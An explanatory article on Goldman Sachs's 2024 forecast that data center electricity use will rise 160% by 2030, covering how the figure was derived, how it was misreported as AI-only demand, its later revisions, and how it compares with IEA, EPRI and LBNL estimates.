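# Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 160% rise in data center power demand by 2030

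## What Goldman Sachs forecast and what the number measures

In April 2024, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that the world's data centers would use 160% more electricity in 2030 than in 2023. Data centers are buildings full of servers, the computers that store files, run websites and business software, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The forecast covers all data center work except cryptocurrency mining. People widely quote the figure as a measure of AI's power needs and as a reason to expect electricity supply to limit AI progress.

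The figure appears in two research reports, both dated 28 April 2024. *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, 2024) examines how data center growth would affect American utilities, power plants and gas pipelines. *AI/data centers' global power surge and the Sustainability impact* (Singer, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole world, including carbon emissions, for clients who invest with environmental and social goals. Both belong to the bank's "Generational Growth" series. The web page for the global report, Goldman Sachs' *GS SUSTAIN* (2024), is dated 30 April, so the report may be cited under either date. On 14 May the bank condensed these two reports and another on Europe into a short article for general readers, Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024). That article made the 160%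 figure widely known and caused some of the later confusion about it.

### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

"Power demand" in the forecast means the amount of electricity that data centers use in a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of use or production, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Davenport and colleagues expected US data centers to add an average load of 28.7 GW by 2030, or about 251 TWh a year.

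Their report also contains a larger figure, 47 GW, which is the new power plant capacity that data centers would require, not the electricity they would use. The analysts assumed that existing plants could serve about half of the extra load, leaving 14.2 GW for new ones. But few plants run at full output all year. A plant's average output as a share of its maximum is its capacity factor, and the analysts put this at 63% for combined-cycle gas plants, 35% for onshore wind, 27% for solar and 15% for "peakers", gas plants that run mainly when demand is high. With the mix of plants they assumed, 47 GW of capacity yields an average of roughly 14 GW.

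### The global and US figures

In the analysts' base case, global data center power use grows by about 650 TWh between 2023 and 2030. It grows by 330 TWh, or 80%, in their low scenario (the bear case) and by 1,000 TWh, or 240%, in their high scenario (the bull case).

If an increase of 650 TWh is 160% of what data centers used in 2023, then they used about 406 TWh that year and would use about 1,056 TWh in 2030. The bear and bull cases imply slightly different starting points, 413 and 417 TWh, because the published figures are rounded. The totals can therefore be given only roughly, as a rise from about 400 to about 1,050 TWh. Growth of 160% over seven years is between 14% and 15% a year.

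Comparing this percentage with other forecasts requires knowing the base year, because consumption was already rising. Both reports put data center use at about 240 TWh in 2020 and cite an estimate of about 350 TWh for 2022 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The same 2030 total would be an increase of about 200% from 2022 or about 340% from 2020.

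| | Bear case | Base case | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global growth, 2023–2030 | 330 TWh (80%) | 650 TWh (160%) | 1,000 TWh (240%) |
| Of which AI | 110 TWh | 200 TWh | 330 TWh |
| Of which non-AI | 225 TWh | 450 TWh | 650 TWh |
| Global use in 2030 (derived) | about 740 TWh | about 1,050 TWh | about 1,400 TWh |
| US use in 2030 | 276 TWh | 398 TWh | 533 TWh |
| Share of US electricity in 2030 | 5% | 8% | 11% |

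Under the forecast, data centers would go from 1–2% of the world's electricity use to 3–4%, adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to the growth of global demand. Singer and colleagues noted that a country using as much electricity as the expected increase would rank among the ten largest consumers.

The United States has a far larger share of the growth than most countries. Davenport and colleagues expected data centers there to go from about 3% of national electricity use to 8%, or 398 TWh, in 2030. Their forecast growth of 251 TWh implies about 147 TWh in 2023, so the American increase is around 170%, slightly steeper than the global one. The US would account for nearly two-fifths of the world's data center electricity in 2030. The analysts expected total US electricity demand to grow by 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2030, after a decade of almost no growth, and attributed 0.9 percentage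 points of that to data centers. Most of the rest came from electrification and new manufacturing.

### How much of the growth is AI

The 160% rise is in power demand from all data centers, though it is commonly misread as a rise in AI's demand alone. In the base case, AI accounts for about 200 of the 650 TWh of growth, a little under a third, and ordinary computing accounts for the other 450 TWh. AI uses about 20% of data center electricity in 2030. Its share of the growth is also close to a third in the bear and bull cases.

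The misreading attributes to AI more than three times the electricity that the analysts did, but it also understates how fast AI's use would grow. One-fifth of 1,050 TWh is 210 TWh, and if 200 TWh of that is new, AI used only about 10 TWh in 2023. Rounding makes that starting figure very uncertain, but AI's own use would clearly grow by far more than 160%.

Excluding AI, data center power use would still more than double in the forecast, from about 400 TWh to about 850 TWh. This depends on the analysts' assumption that AI mostly adds to other computing rather than replacing it. They attributed the non-AI growth to rising demand for data and to server efficiency no longer improving fast enough to offset it. Between 2015 and 2019, data centers' workload nearly tripled while their electricity use stayed roughly flat, but the analysts did not expect that to happen again.

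Most of the added electricity in the forecast goes to work other than AI, so it is only partly right to call the increase "driven by AI". AI is the newest and fastest-growing source of demand, and without it the increase would be closer to 110% than 160%.

### How the wording drifted

In the April reports, Goldman Sachs analysts assumed that "data center power demand excluding cryptocurrency will grow by 160% in 2030" from 2023 levels, and they attributed the growth to AI, other data demand and slowing efficiency gains. The May article named only AI in its headline and opened by comparing a ChatGPT query with a Google search. Its text mentions slowing efficiency gains and puts AI at about 19% of data center demand by 2028, so readers could infer that AI was the smaller part. The article doesn't give a base year for the 160%.

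Two other numbers in the article are easy to misread. In the reports, AI's annual power use is about 200 TWh higher in 2030 than in 2023, but the article puts AI's contribution at "on the order of 200 terawatt-hours per year between 2023 and 2030", which could also mean 200 TWh of new demand every year, for a total of 1,400 TWh. The article also mistakenly gives the rise in US power demand between 2022 and 2030 as "roughly 2.4%", which is the yearly rate and compounds to about 21% over eight years.

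From the start, press coverage tended to emphasize AI. TradingView's early item *Goldman Sachs sees power consumption surge across US, Europe on AI boom* attributed higher electricity use in both regions primarily to AI data centers, although the analysts had attributed well under half of US growth to data centers of any kind. Goldman's own public writing has the same problem. *Is nuclear energy the answer to AI data centers power consumption* has a heading about how much AI power consumption will rise, but the figure beneath it is for all data centers, this time with the 2023 base year.

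The figure reappeared in 2025 as if it were new. Goldman Sachs' *Powering the AI Era* (2025), a brochure from the bank's investment banking division, forecasts that data center power demand will rise 160% by 2030 "as a result of AI workloads". It gives no base year and cites only "GS Research" for the figure. On 27 October 2025, the Indian news agency ANI attributed the claim to "a report by Goldman Sachs" without mentioning 2024, and quoted a sentence that matches the brochure almost word for word. Newspapers ran the story under headlines such as The Tribune's *AI Data centers to drive 160% surge in power demand by 2030* (2025) and Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Centers to Transform Energy Landscape with 160% Rise in Demand* (2025). Read literally, The Tribune's headline means that power demand in general will rise by 160%.

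By then the figure was also out of date. Goldman's analysts had raised it to as much as 165% in February, in Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025), an article the brochure cites for a different statistic. They have since raised it to 220%, in Goldman Sachs' *GS SUSTAIN* (2026).

### A report for investors

The April reports are equity research, which banks produce to help clients decide which shares to buy and sell. Davenport and colleagues argued that investors were underrating the companies that would supply data centers with power, and highlighted 16 stocks rated "Buy". The first coverage also treated the research as stock advice. The headline of Benzinga's *AI Data Centers Drive Electricity Demand* (2024) continues "Goldman Sachs Picks 16 Stocks To Play The Trend".

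The first page of each report has a notice that Goldman does business, or seeks to, with companies its analysts cover, and that this could affect the objectivity of the research. In the US report, Goldman also disclosed that it was advising on a strategic transaction involving Dominion Energy or one of its affiliates. Dominion, the report's main case study, is the utility that serves the data centers of Northern Virginia, the largest such cluster in the country. It was "Not Rated" in the report, so it was not among the 16 recommended stocks. The analysts' pay depended partly on the bank's overall profits, including investment banking revenue, though they certified that no part of their pay was tied to the specific views in the report.

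None of this shows that the 160% is inflated. General conflict notices are routine in equity research, and the Dominion work has little bearing on the global figure, which came from a model that the bank's sustainability research team built. According to the case study, Dominion forecast that data center load in its territory would grow 109% by 2030, well below the rate Goldman projected for the country. The analysts also published a bear case with half the growth of their base case and named the developments that could lead to it, such as better efficiency or fewer server purchases.

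The purpose of the reports affects how much weight the forecast deserves. They recommended stocks on the basis of strong growth in power demand, so the analysts had a commercial interest in the theme, even if it didn't affect their calculations. That interest is clearer in Goldman Sachs' 2025 brochure, where bankers who arrange financing for data centers and power plants use the figure to argue that power is the most pressing bottleneck for AI. According to its disclaimer, the brochure is not a product of the research division. The forecast is also hard to check independently, because the public versions of the April reports are redacted and Goldman directs anyone who wants the underlying models to a representative of the bank.

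## How the forecast was calculated

Goldman's analysts separately forecast how much electricity AI and all other data center work would use, then added the two. For the non-AI work, they projected the amount of work and the electricity needed per unit of work. For AI, they relied mainly on a count of servers. They then estimated how many new power plants the American share of the growth would require.

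### The slowdown in efficiency gains

Data center electricity use stayed flat between 2015 and 2019, even though workload nearly tripled, for two reasons. Power intensity (electricity used per unit of computing work) fell by about 15% a year in cloud and "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run. Work also moved to these centers from smaller ones that needed far more electricity for the same job. Without this shift, a tripled workload would still have needed about 50% more electricity, because four years of 15% reductions cut power intensity by 48%.

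By 2020, cloud and hyperscale centers handled more than 90% of the work, so little of that shift remained. The analysts also concluded that efficiency gains in those centers had slowed to 1–2% a year in 2020–22. The slowdown mattered because past gains had been large. Singer and colleagues estimated that without the improvements since 2015, data centers would have used over 750 TWh more in 2023, nearly tripling their consumption.

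The analysts inferred the 1–2% efficiency gain from the growth in electricity use and workload. Their figures for electricity use, 240 TWh in 2020 and 350 TWh in 2022, imply growth of 21% a year. Workload was growing by 20–25% a year, so electricity use was rising almost as fast as workload and efficiency could have improved only slightly.

That inference depends heavily on the 350 TWh figure. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found that the IEA had also published a range of 240–340 TWh for 2022. They rated the work behind that range "high" in quality and the work behind the 350 TWh figure "medium", because the latter relied on older government estimates. If workload grew 22.5% a year, 340 TWh in 2022 would imply efficiency gains of about 3% a year, 290 TWh about 10%, and 240 TWh about 18%, which would mean that efficiency gains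 had not slowed. The workload figures are also uncertain, since Goldman extrapolated them from projections by the network equipment maker Cisco. Davenport and colleagues acknowledged that companies reported inconsistently and that they themselves had estimated or inferred efficiency for some years.

There is better evidence that electricity use had started to climb. Mytton argues in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that only two research groups produce reliable estimates, and cites one of them, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which estimated that US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. LBNL attributed about 40 TWh of the 2023 total to AI servers. Electricity use by other computing therefore grew by nearly 80% or more in five years, so efficiency gains were no longer offsetting growth in demand.

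The slowdown in efficiency gains was probably milder than Goldman thought. Kamiya and Coroamă estimated that data centers used 300–380 TWh of electricity globally in 2023. Given use of 240 TWh in 2020 and the same workload growth, that implies efficiency gains of roughly 5–12% a year.

### Computing other than AI

For 2026–30, the analysts assumed that non-AI workload would grow by 12–18% a year, more slowly than before, because the market was maturing and AI would take over some of the demand. They expected efficiency gains to recover slightly, to an average of 3% a year in 2024–30, because companies facing large power needs would try harder to save electricity. They used gains of 7% a year in the bear case and none in the bull case.

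A simple reconstruction comes close to their results. If data centers use 400 TWh in 2023, workload grows 15% a year for seven years, and efficiency gains cut the electricity needed per unit of work by 3% a year, then electricity use in 2030 is 400 × (1.15 × 0.97)⁷, or about 860 TWh, an increase of 460 TWh.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth by 2030, reconstructed | Growth by 2030, Goldman |
|---|---|---|
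| 7% (bear case) | 240 TWh | 225 TWh |
| 3% (base case) | 460 TWh | 450 TWh |
| 0% (bull case) | 660 TWh | 650 TWh |

Goldman's model is more detailed, but the match suggests the efficiency assumption explains most of the difference between the three cases. If gains returned to 15% a year, non-AI electricity use in the reconstruction would fall by about 60 TWh. Workload growth matters almost as much. With 3% efficiency gains, workload growth of 12% a year adds about 315 TWh, and 18% adds about 630 TWh.

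The workload assumption also reflects the analysts' view that AI would replace little existing work beyond the overlap they allowed for. Replacing web search, the most obvious candidate, would barely change the forecast. The IEA calculated in 2026 that using simple AI text queries for every conventional internet search would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data center consumption. To change the forecast much, AI would have to replace heavier work, such as business software or data processing. The analysts did not estimate how much of that work it might replace.

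### Two ways to forecast AI's electricity use

The analysts calculated AI's electricity use in two ways and gave more weight to the one based on server sales. Goldman's technology analysts expected AI server shipments to grow by 76% a year in 2024–26 and revenue from them by 50% a year, which implies that the average price would fall by about 15% a year. They expected buyers to favor high-power servers for training AI models at first, then move toward cheaper, lower-power ones as inference (running trained models for users) became more important.

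The analysts assumed that each server is replaced after five years and that power efficiency improves by 5–8% a year. The servers running in 2030 are therefore those shipped in 2026–30. After sales level off, the number in operation can keep growing because the servers being retired date from years when fewer were sold. This is why the analysts forecast a sharp rise in AI electricity use even though they expected server revenue to be roughly flat in 2027–30.

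The alternative method starts from a forecast by Goldman's China internet and telecom team of how much computing AI users will want. The analysts assumed that the electricity needed per unit of computing would fall by 8–15% a year, similar to the gains in non-AI computing in 2015–20. They assumed a slower decline of 5–8% in the server method because efficient new machines take time to spread.

Together, the two methods produced the base-case increase of about 200 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă list the model's AI totals as 12 TWh in 2023 and 209 TWh in 2030. The 2023 total looks low, because only 4 TWh of it is in the United States, a tenth of LBNL's estimate for the same year. If Goldman counted some AI use as ordinary computing, part of the apparent slowdown in efficiency gains was the early growth of AI.

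### More power per server, less per calculation

The analysts compared three servers from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, to show how AI hardware was changing. Speed is in petaFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second.

| NVIDIA server | Speed (petaFLOPS) | Maximum power | Power per petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100 | 5 | 6.5 kW | 1.30 kW |
| DGX H100 | 32 | 10.2 kW | 0.32 kW |
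| DGX B200 | 72 | 14.3 kW | 0.20 kW |

The newest server draws more than twice as much power as the oldest but needs about 85% less power per unit of computing. Whether total electricity use rises therefore depends on how many servers customers buy.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement from the A100 server to the H100 server because their speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic. The 5 petaFLOPS that NVIDIA gives for the A100 server matches eight chips at 624 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) each, which is NVIDIA's rating for 16-bit numbers. The speeds for the H100 and B200 servers are for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. NVIDIA (2023) rates the H100 chip at 1,979 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so a server with eight of them reaches about 16 petaFLOPS and needs 0.64 kW per petaFLOPS. With 16-bit numbers for both servers, power intensity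 halved between the A100 and the H100, instead of falling by three-quarters.

Switching to 8-bit numbers saves electricity when a model works equally well with them, but developers can't keep halving the precision indefinitely. A halving in one chip generation, or about two years, is still much faster than the 5–8% a year in the server method. The ratings are for new machines at full speed, while the forecast covers a mix of old and new machines in everyday use.

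### What a customer does when servers improve

The analysts illustrated the uncertainty about sales with a thought experiment. A customer plans to buy ten AI servers when a new model appears that is ten times as fast and costs five times as much. Assuming enough power is available, the customer's response depends on what limits its purchases. The last column below, added to Goldman's example, uses the power ratings of the A100 for the old servers and the B200 for the new ones.

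| What limits the customer | Servers bought | Spending | Computing | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 old | 1x | 1x | 65 kW |
| Nothing | 10 new | 5x | 10x | 143 kW |
| Budget | 2 new | 1x | 2x | 29 kW |
| Need for computing | 1 new | 0.5x | 1x | 14 kW |

Davenport and colleagues forecast that server revenue would level off after 2026. They wrote that these estimates "imply budgets are a constraint", meaning that customers buy more productive servers with the money they have. They said electricity use could be well above their base case if customers kept buying regardless of cost, and below it if better servers led customers to buy fewer.

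With a fixed budget, this customer would use less than half as much power as originally planned. AI electricity use rises in Goldman's forecast because budgets grow quickly until 2026 and the total number of servers keeps increasing.

Budgets have since grown rapidly rather than leveling off. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and was likely to rise another 75% in 2026. Kamiya and Coroamă roughly calculate that every 100 TWh of yearly AI use requires more than $340 billion of chips, so Goldman's 200 TWh would require around $680 billion. The companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 would total over $1.1 trillion, though only part of that goes to chips. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast in March 2026 in a report whose subtitle referred to "rising hyperscaler reinvestment".

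### Whether cheaper computing raises total use

When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people may use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if total consumption rises as a result. The issue became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. Alberto Gandolfi, who leads European utilities research at Goldman Sachs, wrote that it was unclear whether DeepSeek would help or hurt the case for rapid data center growth in Europe. A later Goldman Sachs report also considered how customers' responses to more efficient chips could raise or lower demand.

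So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Even so, electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Major AI providers reported that over the past year their active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold. People were also using AI more for work such as making videos or carrying out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

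This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more capable, and investors paid for much of the expansion before customers did, so electricity use might have risen even without cheaper computing. Greater efficiency also doesn't always raise consumption, which stayed flat in 2015–19. But the recent figures are evidence against the bear case's reasoning that more efficient AI servers lead customers to buy fewer of them.

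### The comparison with a Google search

According to the reports, a ChatGPT query uses 6 to 10 times as much electricity as a Google search. The analysts' chart gives 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) for ChatGPT and 0.3 Wh for Google. This comparison is often quoted alongside the 160% forecast, but the analysts offered it as an illustration. They did not count queries in either of their methods for estimating AI power demand, so correcting the figure does not change the forecast.

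The ChatGPT figure is now about ten times too high for an ordinary text query. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, traces the change from an early estimate of about 3 Wh to a 2025 estimate of about 0.3 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining the calculation. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. These lower figures are close to the one for a Google search in Goldman's chart.

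Some high estimates came from tests that did not resemble a commercial service. AI companies save energy by batching, which means processing many requests together. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes an earlier test without batching that averaged 4 Wh per prompt. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that estimates that left out basic techniques such as batching were 4 to 20 times too high.

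A low figure for a typical query can also mislead, because some requests use far more energy than others. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length, and 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent, which writes and tests software in many steps. The higher values are less certain. For example, nearly all the estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modeling study.

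If a billion people each asked ten short questions a day, answering them would use about 1.2 TWh a year. If each of them gave a coding agent one task a day instead, the total would be about 55 TWh a year, over a quarter of the growth in AI power demand in Goldman's base case.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modeled AI electricity use for Australian universities. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of prompts gave a total about 3.4 times too low for present use, and about 15 times too low in a scenario of heavy AI use in 2030. One reason is that a single prompt can trigger many more requests that the user never sees. The results are modeled because AI companies publish little about how much energy different tasks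 use.

### From electricity demand to power plants

The analysts estimated that the US would need 47 GW of new power plants. They first compared the expected regional spread of data centers with forecasts of spare generating capacity, and concluded that existing plants could cover about half of the added load. They based the mix of new plants on utilities' recent plans, with gas providing 60% of the new electricity and wind and solar 40%.

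| Type of plant | New capacity | Capacity factor | Average output | Cost per kW | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 9 GW | 63% | 5.7 GW | $1,000 | $9 billion |
| Gas peakers | 19 GW | 15% | 2.9 GW | $750 | $14 billion |
| Onshore wind | 6 GW | 35% | 2.1 GW | $1,600 | $10 billion |
| Solar | 13 GW | 27% | 3.5 GW | $1,300 | $17 billion |
| Total | 47 GW | 30% | about 14 GW | | about $50 billion |

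The arithmetic is correct, but the 47 GW figure depends on the mix of plants. Peakers make up 40% of the new capacity but provide only a fifth of the electricity. Combined-cycle plants alone could supply the same average output with about 22.5 GW of capacity, at less than half the cost. But the grid also has to meet peak demand, which is what peakers are for.

The forecast for new US generating capacity ranges from about 23 GW and $24 billion of investment in the bear case to 57 GW and $65 billion in the bull case. US data center power use grows about 54% more in the bull case than in the base case, but new capacity is only 21% higher, so existing plants would have to meet more of the demand or new plants would have to produce more electricity per GW of capacity.

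The $50 billion covers only power plants and is about 8% of what the analysts expected the country to spend on new generation through 2030. They estimated another $19 billion for transmission lines by scaling up a $5 billion program meant to support 7.5 GW of data center demand in the mid-Atlantic region.

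## How the forecast changed and how others' estimates compare

Goldman has raised its forecast at least four times since April 2024. The increases were small until 2026, when its analysts concluded that technology companies would spend far more on AI than they had assumed.

### From 160% to 220%

The forecast rose to 165% within seven months. In a report dated 3 November 2024, analysts at Goldman Sachs wrote that they "continue to see" growth of 165% between 2023 and 2030, so they had probably made the change earlier. They kept their main US forecasts, including that data centers would use 8% of the country's electricity in 2030. They calculated that supplying all the global growth with nuclear power would take 85–90 GW of reactors with a capacity factor of 90%. Those reactors would generate 670–710 TWh a year, slightly more than the 650 TWh in the April forecast.

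The new figure became well known in February 2025 through a Goldman Sachs article on the work of a different team, which covers telecoms and digital infrastructure. AI's share of the forecast had risen, though the total had barely changed. This team put AI at 14% of data center power use at the time and 27% in 2027, whereas the bank's May 2024 article had expected about 19% in 2028. The team forecast a total load of 84 GW in 2027, including about 23 GW for AI. Running all year, the AI load would use about 200 TWh, roughly what the April 2024 model forecast for AI in 2030. The two teams may have defined AI computing differently, which would explain part of the gap.

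Later in 2025, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast to 175%, or roughly 720 TWh of growth. It made its first large revision in February 2026. *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure!* (2026), by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the new forecast at 220%, or 905 TWh of growth. If that growth is measured from 2023, data centers used about 411 TWh that year and would use about 1,320 TWh in 2030.

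The bank's technology analysts now expected manufacturers to ship more AI servers and data centers to open faster. They also expected companies to use more high-power servers for inference than the 2024 forecast had assumed. These changes stemmed from higher expected spending. In two months, Goldman's analysts had added over $300 billion to what they expected hyperscalers to spend on capital projects and research in 2026–27.

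New hardware also pushed the forecast up. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman found that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers do 16% more computing per unit of power than the previous generation, Blackwell, but each server can draw 68% more power. A Rubin server is therefore nearly twice as fast (1.16 × 1.68 = 1.95). Customers use less electricity only if they buy over 40% fewer servers.

The US accounted for most of the growth added to the forecast. The analysts expected it to contribute about 60% of the 905 TWh increase, up from about half in the previous forecast. Adding that growth to the roughly 147 TWh that Goldman estimates US data centers used in 2023 gives about 690 TWh in 2030, compared with 398 TWh in the April 2024 base case.

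### The change of base year

In September 2026 Goldman raised the forecast again and expressed it as growth from 2025. It expected data centers to use 170% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, up from its previous forecast of 117%, 赵 reports in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本*, another Wallstreetcn article. 金融界's *算力狂飙下的能源悖论？* (2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to a Goldman podcast. The US forecast for 2030 rose from 83 GW to 108 GW. Goldman had also raised its forecast of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and vacancy rates in the main US data center markets had fallen to 1–2%.

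Neither article compares the new forecast with 2023, but the increase can be inferred from the growth rates. Growth of 117% multiplies the 2025 level by 2.17, and growth of 170% multiplies it by 2.70, so the new total for 2030 is 24% higher than the old one, whatever data centers used in 2025. If the 117% is February's 220% restated, the new total is 24% above 1,320 TWh, or about 1,640 TWh. That is about 300% more than in 2023.

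Two details support this reading. The forecast that Goldman replaced in September had total US electricity demand growing 3.2% a year, the same rate as in the February forecast. The February report also had world data center capacity rising from 74 GW in 2025 to 167 GW in 2030, a 126% increase, which is close to 117%. Capacity and electricity use can grow at different rates because data centers are fuller in some years than in others.

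The inference implies that data centers used about 610 TWh in 2025, well above the roughly 485 TWh implied by the IEA's figures. Brian Singer, who led the 2024 global report, said that the electricity AI adds between the start of 2024 and the end of 2030 would equal Japan's total consumption, roughly 900–1,000 TWh a year. If he meant AI alone, total data center growth of about 1,230 TWh is plausible. If he meant all data centers, growth since 2023 would be closer to 230% than 300%. The 300% figure fits the February forecast better, but it remains an inference.

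Goldman's 2024 forecast of 160% growth is easy to confuse with its 2026 forecast of 170%, which uses a different base year and implies much faster growth. The 2024 forecast meant 650 TWh of growth over seven years, or 14–15% a year, while the 2026 forecast means more than 1,000 TWh over five years, or 22% a year. Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, reported the 170% figure in October without the earlier one. Mills took it from a paper by Goldman's investment bankers, who expected the US to account for more than 60% of the growth.

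### The IEA's scenarios

The IEA estimates data center electricity use from the number of servers in operation, the power they draw and the extra electricity needed for cooling and other building systems. It then projects future use under several sets of assumptions. The central case in its 2025 report assumed that the industry would develop broadly as expected. Other cases assumed faster AI adoption, greater efficiency, or delays and weaker demand.

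*Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of that IEA report, projects in its central case that data centers will use 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. The scenarios diverge after that, ranging from about 700 TWh to 1,700 TWh in 2035.

A year later, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew 3%. But the IEA raised its 2030 forecast only to about 950 TWh. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages of energy equipment and computer parts kept the outlook close to the previous one.

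The IEA raised its estimate slightly in November 2026, in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, to about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects policies that governments have adopted or formally put forward. Part of the increase from 950 TWh may be rounding.

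### The American estimates

In 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded largely by utilities, projected that US data centers would use between 196 TWh and 403 TWh in 2030, or 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity. It applied four growth rates, from 3.7% to 15% a year, to an estimate of about 152 TWh for 2023.

In 2026 EPRI switched to counting actual projects according to their stage of construction, since a data center that is already being built is more likely to open than one that has only been proposed. The new range for 2030 is 380–790 TWh, or 9–17% of US electricity. Both ends are nearly double what EPRI estimated two years earlier.

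LBNL uses equipment shipments to estimate how many servers, storage devices and network devices are in use, allowing for the retirement of old ones. It then multiplies by the power each type draws and adds cooling. This method works well for the recent past because shipments are recorded. Forecasts require assumptions about future sales, so LBNL gives ranges for them. In December 2024 it expected data centers to use 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028. In June 2026 it forecast 11.8% for 2030, with a range of 9.5–15.3%.

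EPRI's pairs of figures imply total US electricity use of about 4,200–4,650 TWh in 2030. LBNL's 11.8% of that total would be roughly 500–550 TWh.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Region | Base year | Use in 2030 | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, April 2024 | World | 2023 | about 1,050 TWh | 740–1,400 TWh | Server sales for AI; workload and efficiency for the rest |
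| Goldman, November 2024 | World | 2023 | about 1,080 TWh (derived) | none given | Same |
| Goldman, 2025 | World | 2023 | about 1,130 TWh (derived) | none given | Same, updated |
| Goldman, February 2026 | World | 2023 | about 1,320 TWh (derived) | none given | Same, with higher server sales |
| Goldman, September 2026 | World | 2025 | about 1,640 TWh (inferred) | none given | Same, with higher spending |
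| IEA, April 2025 | World | 2024 | 945 TWh | 700–1,700 TWh in 2035 | Equipment model with scenarios |
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 2025 | about 950 TWh | none given | Same, held down by bottlenecks |
| IEA, November 2026 | World | not given | about 1,000 TWh | none given | Stated Policies Scenario |
| Goldman, April 2024 | US | 2023 | 398 TWh (8%) | 276–533 TWh | As for the world |
| Goldman, February 2026 | US | 2023 | about 690 TWh (derived) | none given | As for the world |
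| Goldman, September 2026 | US | 2025 | 900–950 TWh (derived) | none given | As for the world |
| EPRI, 2024 | US | 2023 | no central figure | 196–403 TWh (4.6–9.1%) | Four growth rates |
| EPRI, 2026 | US | not given | no central figure | 380–790 TWh (9–17%) | Projects by stage of construction |
| LBNL, June 2026 | US | not given | 11.8%, or about 500–550 TWh (derived) | 9.5–15.3% | Equipment shipments |

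In 2024, Goldman's forecast for US data center power demand was at the high end of estimates. Its base case of 398 TWh almost equaled EPRI's highest scenario. Two years later, that figure is close to the bottom of EPRI's range and below LBNL's central estimate. Since EPRI and LBNL use different methods and don't recommend stocks, their agreement is good evidence that Goldman's original US forecast was too low.

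Goldman's September forecast of 108 GW is again at the high end. It comes to about 950 TWh a year if 108 GW is the average load, or about 900 TWh if scaled from the February figures. Both totals are above EPRI's highest figure, and either would mean that American data centers alone use nearly as much electricity in 2030 as the IEA expects data centers to use worldwide.

Planned construction would support an even faster rise. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports Goldman's finding that another 52 GW of US capacity could come online in 2028, though builders have yet to start about half of it. That addition would exceed the total US capacity in 2025, which the bank's February report put at 32 GW. The capacity added each year would nearly triple, from 18 GW in 2026 to 52 GW in 2028. The headline of 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026)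 mistakenly applies that increase to power demand.

### Why Goldman and the IEA disagree

The IEA's global forecasts have stayed below even Goldman's 2024 forecast, partly because the two differ on how much electricity data centers use now. Goldman's figure for 2023, about 411 TWh, is almost the same as the IEA's for 2024, and by 2025 the gap seems to have widened to about 125 TWh. Growth of 170% from the IEA's 2025 level would give about 1,310 TWh. If the September inference is right, about half of the gap between 1,000 and 1,640 TWh comes from different estimates of current use, and the other half from different expectations of growth.

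Goldman and the IEA disagree about growth largely because they treat supply limits differently. Goldman bases its AI forecast on server sales, so the forecast rises with companies' budgets. The IEA gives more weight to possible server delays from shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. Goldman's analysts also recognize these shortages, but they expect companies to get around some of them by generating electricity at their data centers, known as behind-the-meter power. 赵 reports that they forecast about 30 GW of on-site gas plants in 2030, producing over 20 GW, or about a fifth of data center demand.

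Goldman and the IEA may disagree more about when demand will grow than about how much. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* argues that bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It also says demand could be higher after 2030, as investment relieves the bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses of AI spread. On that view, some of the growth Goldman expects by 2030 would come a few years later.

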